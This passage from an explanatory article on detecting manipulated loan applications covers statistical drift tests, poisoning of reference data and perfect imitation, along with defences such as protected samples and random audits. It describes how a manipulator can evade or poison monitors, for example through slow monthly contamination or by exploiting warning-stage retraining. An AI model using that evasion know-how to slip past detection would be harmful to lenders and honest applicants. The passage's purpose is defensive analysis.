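| Conditional MMD, no ratio needed | 5.6%, 49.0% | 8.2%, 100% |

When a few reference applications must represent many recent ones, the weighted tests lose nearly all their power. With smaller samples, a poorly estimated ratio can cause false alarms instead. In the bounded setting with a sample size of 200, the classifier test raised an alarm in 21.6% of the runs that contained no change.

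The rate of false alarms also depends on how the lender estimates the ratio. On a dataset of superconductors with 81 features, Lee and colleagues drew the outcomes at random, so their distribution given the features did not change. Several tests, particularly the classifier test, still raised too many alarms when a linear model estimated the ratio. A more flexible model reduced these false alarms considerably. After such an alarm, a lender would have to check the model used to estimate the ratio before suspecting a broker.

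### False alarms and missed changes in practice

The theorem's extreme cases, such as honest incomes that depend on the thirtieth decimal of a loan amount, are implausible, so they do little to explain why conditional tests fail on ordinary data. In December 2025, he and colleagues looked for the reason by studying a kernel-based test. Like the generalised covariance measure, it predicts two variables from the context and checks whether the prediction errors are related. The test gives more weight to pairs of observations with similar contexts.

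The simulations used 200 observations to fit the predictions and another 200 for the test, with three context variables and a significance level of 5%. When both variables depended on the same context variable, the test raised false alarms in 21% of 100 runs. When they depended on different ones, the rate was 10%. The test missed real dependence in 0% of runs in the first case and 8% in the second. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 100 runs, but 21% is too far above 5% to be chance.

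He and colleagues trace the false alarms to errors in the predictions. Suppose one model underestimates incomes for medium-sized loans, and another underestimates how many recent applications were for medium-sized loans. Both errors will then tend to be positive for the same applications, and the test will wrongly register a change in incomes. They also prove that more test data make the problem worse if the models stay the same. The alarm threshold falls as the test sample grows but the bias does not, so a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain. The lender should therefore improve its prediction models whenever it enlarges its test samples.

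Their analysis also explains some missed changes. The plain generalised covariance measure averages the products of the errors over all contexts, so positive and negative relationships can cancel out. In one simulation, two variables were positively related in some contexts and negatively in others, with an average of zero, and the covariance test could not detect this with any amount of data. For the lender, the equivalent would be brokers inflating incomes on small loans while other applicants understate theirs on large ones.

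The kernel test can find such patterns if it compares contexts over the right distance. A kernel that is too wide averages the opposite effects away, while one that is too narrow leaves too few observations to compare. He and colleagues chose the width with the highest estimated power on separate training data, which greatly reduced missed changes. However, with only 200 training observations, this method tended to choose widths at which the prediction errors looked like real dependence. With 1,000 training observations, false alarms stayed under control at every width they tried.

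The researchers found the same sensitivity in photographs of faces. They tested whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps to estimate a person's age when the rest of the picture is visible. With a neural network pretrained on a large collection of images, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggests that no single region is essential. When they trained the same network from scratch, its age estimates were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. The true answer is unknown, so some of the high p-values may also be missed effects. Because the test's conclusion depends on how well someone trained the network, it is weak evidence against a broker.

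### Contaminated reference data

A manipulator who knows about the monitoring can also influence what the lender regards as normal. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) consider an adversary who injects false data into a stream that a model keeps learning from. The false data can make the system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that inject individual false inputs from attacks that imitate a whole new pattern, and they argue that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from injected drift.

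Contamination weakens a test by shrinking the difference it has to detect. If the broker was already coaching clients during half of the reference period, 25% of the broker's reference clients would state two to three years in the job, instead of 20%. The lender would then have to detect a rise from 25% to 30%, which would take about 25,000 applications per window instead of 5,900, even if it tested exactly the right broker. If the coaching covered the whole reference period at full strength, there would be no difference to detect.

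A lender that compares each month's applications with the previous month's makes its reference sample easy to contaminate, because each month's data becomes the next reference sample. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and the broker coaches just enough clients to raise the share by one percentage point each month. Each comparison then has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% expected with honest data. After ten months the share has reached 30%. A comparison with the original reference sample would detect this increase about 95% of the time.

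An adversary can also exploit an alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that many detectors have two levels of alarm. At the first, a warning, the system starts storing recent inputs. If the change continues, the system replaces its model with one trained on those inputs. Someone who triggers a warning and keeps submitting false applications can therefore supply much of the new model's training data. If the lender also renews its reference sample after each alarm, the manipulation becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons.

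Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that learns a compressed description of the stream and limits the influence of corrupted inputs on what it learns. This should help most against false inputs that look unusual. Each coached application looks ordinary on its own, so a method that discounts outliers may give it full weight.

### Perfect imitation

The KL divergence gives an upper limit on the power of every test, including those nobody has invented yet. For n independent deployment applications and a reference sample of any size,

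$$\text{power}\le\alpha+\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\,D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)}$$

In the coached broker's case, the divergence of the pooled job-tenure attribute was 0.000078. With 1,000 new applications, no test that uses only that attribute can have more than 25% power at the 5% level, whatever its statistic or the size of its reference sample. Adding the broker's identity to the data raises the divergence, and therefore this limit.

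If the manipulated applications make the deployment distribution identical to the reference distribution, D is zero and no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate. This also holds for conditional tests, because identical joint distributions have identical conditional distributions.

Sethi and Kantardzic call this situation "data nullification", a term they take from Kantchelian and colleagues. An adversary who has learned enough about the training data can copy legitimate inputs so well that the two classes overlap. Retraining does not help, because the same values now occur in both classes. The defender has to examine cases by hand and find new features that separate the classes. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore argue that defenders should prioritize keeping adversaries from learning this much, even if that makes evasion slightly easier, because a defender can recover from a successful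 attack that leaves a trace.

Although perfect imitation cannot raise the overall approval rate, the lender would notice the extra bad risks only when the borrowers stopped paying.

### What the lender can do in reply

In addition to the reference sample it updates every month, the lender can keep a second one that submitters cannot influence. Applications from before the scoring rule existed are suitable, as are records from people who had nothing to gain, like the household surveys that Camacho and Conover used in Colombia. The lender should add new applications only after verifying them. It should also restrict access, because a broker who obtained the sample would know what to imitate.

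However, a protected sample becomes outdated. After two years, many differences from it will be natural drift, which can hide a manipulation or cause false alarms. Comparing inputs with both the protected sample and the monthly reference helps the lender interpret a change. A sudden jump shows up against either one, while a slow increase shows up mainly against the protected sample. A difference that shows up mainly against the protected sample does not prove manipulation, but it does show that updating the monthly reference would hide the change.

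**New features.** Perfect imitation covers only the features the manipulator knows about and can control. If the lender adds a new feature V, the old features still show no divergence, so by the chain rule all the evidence comes from how V has changed among applications that otherwise look the same. Suppose 4% of applications are perfect imitations and the lender starts checking whether the stated employer appears in the company register. The check fails for 2% of honest applications and half of the imitations, so the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. About 1,200 applications per window are enough to detect this rise with 80% power, whereas no number would be enough without the check.

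The lender also needs reference values for the new feature, which it won't have if it starts recording V only after it suspects manipulation. It could look up the register entries for old applications or begin collecting a few extra features in advance. Brokers will eventually learn about the check and name real employers, so the benefit may not last.

**Sampled audits.** The lender can choose some applications at random and check the statements with the employer or tax office. It then no longer has to infer false statements from a change in a distribution. If a fraction ε of applications is false and the checks are reliable, the probability that m audits find at least one is

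$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Coaching has altered at least 10% of the coached broker's applications, so 29 audits of that broker's clients would find at least one false application with 95% probability. The fraction is only 0.5% among all applications, so the lender would need about 600 random audits to reach the same probability. That is far fewer than the 101,000 applications per window that the aggregate test needs, though an audit costs much more than a statistical test. Audits work as well against perfect imitation, since they do not depend on what the application looks like.

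One false statement may be an honest mistake. If 2% of honest applications contain such an error, the lender could audit 40 of a broker's clients and act only if it finds three or more errors. An honest broker would reach this threshold about 5% of the time, and the coached broker about 87% of the time.

The lender must choose which applications to audit at random, after it has received them. If brokers know that audits cover only large loans, they can confine false statements to small ones. The lender can also audit applications that its conditional tests flag, but it should keep those results separate when it estimates how common manipulation is. Random audits can put an upper limit on the rate of manipulation, which a drift test that raises no alarm cannot do. If 300 randomly chosen applications contain no false statements, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all applications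 contain one. It can then add the 300 verified applications to its protected reference sample.
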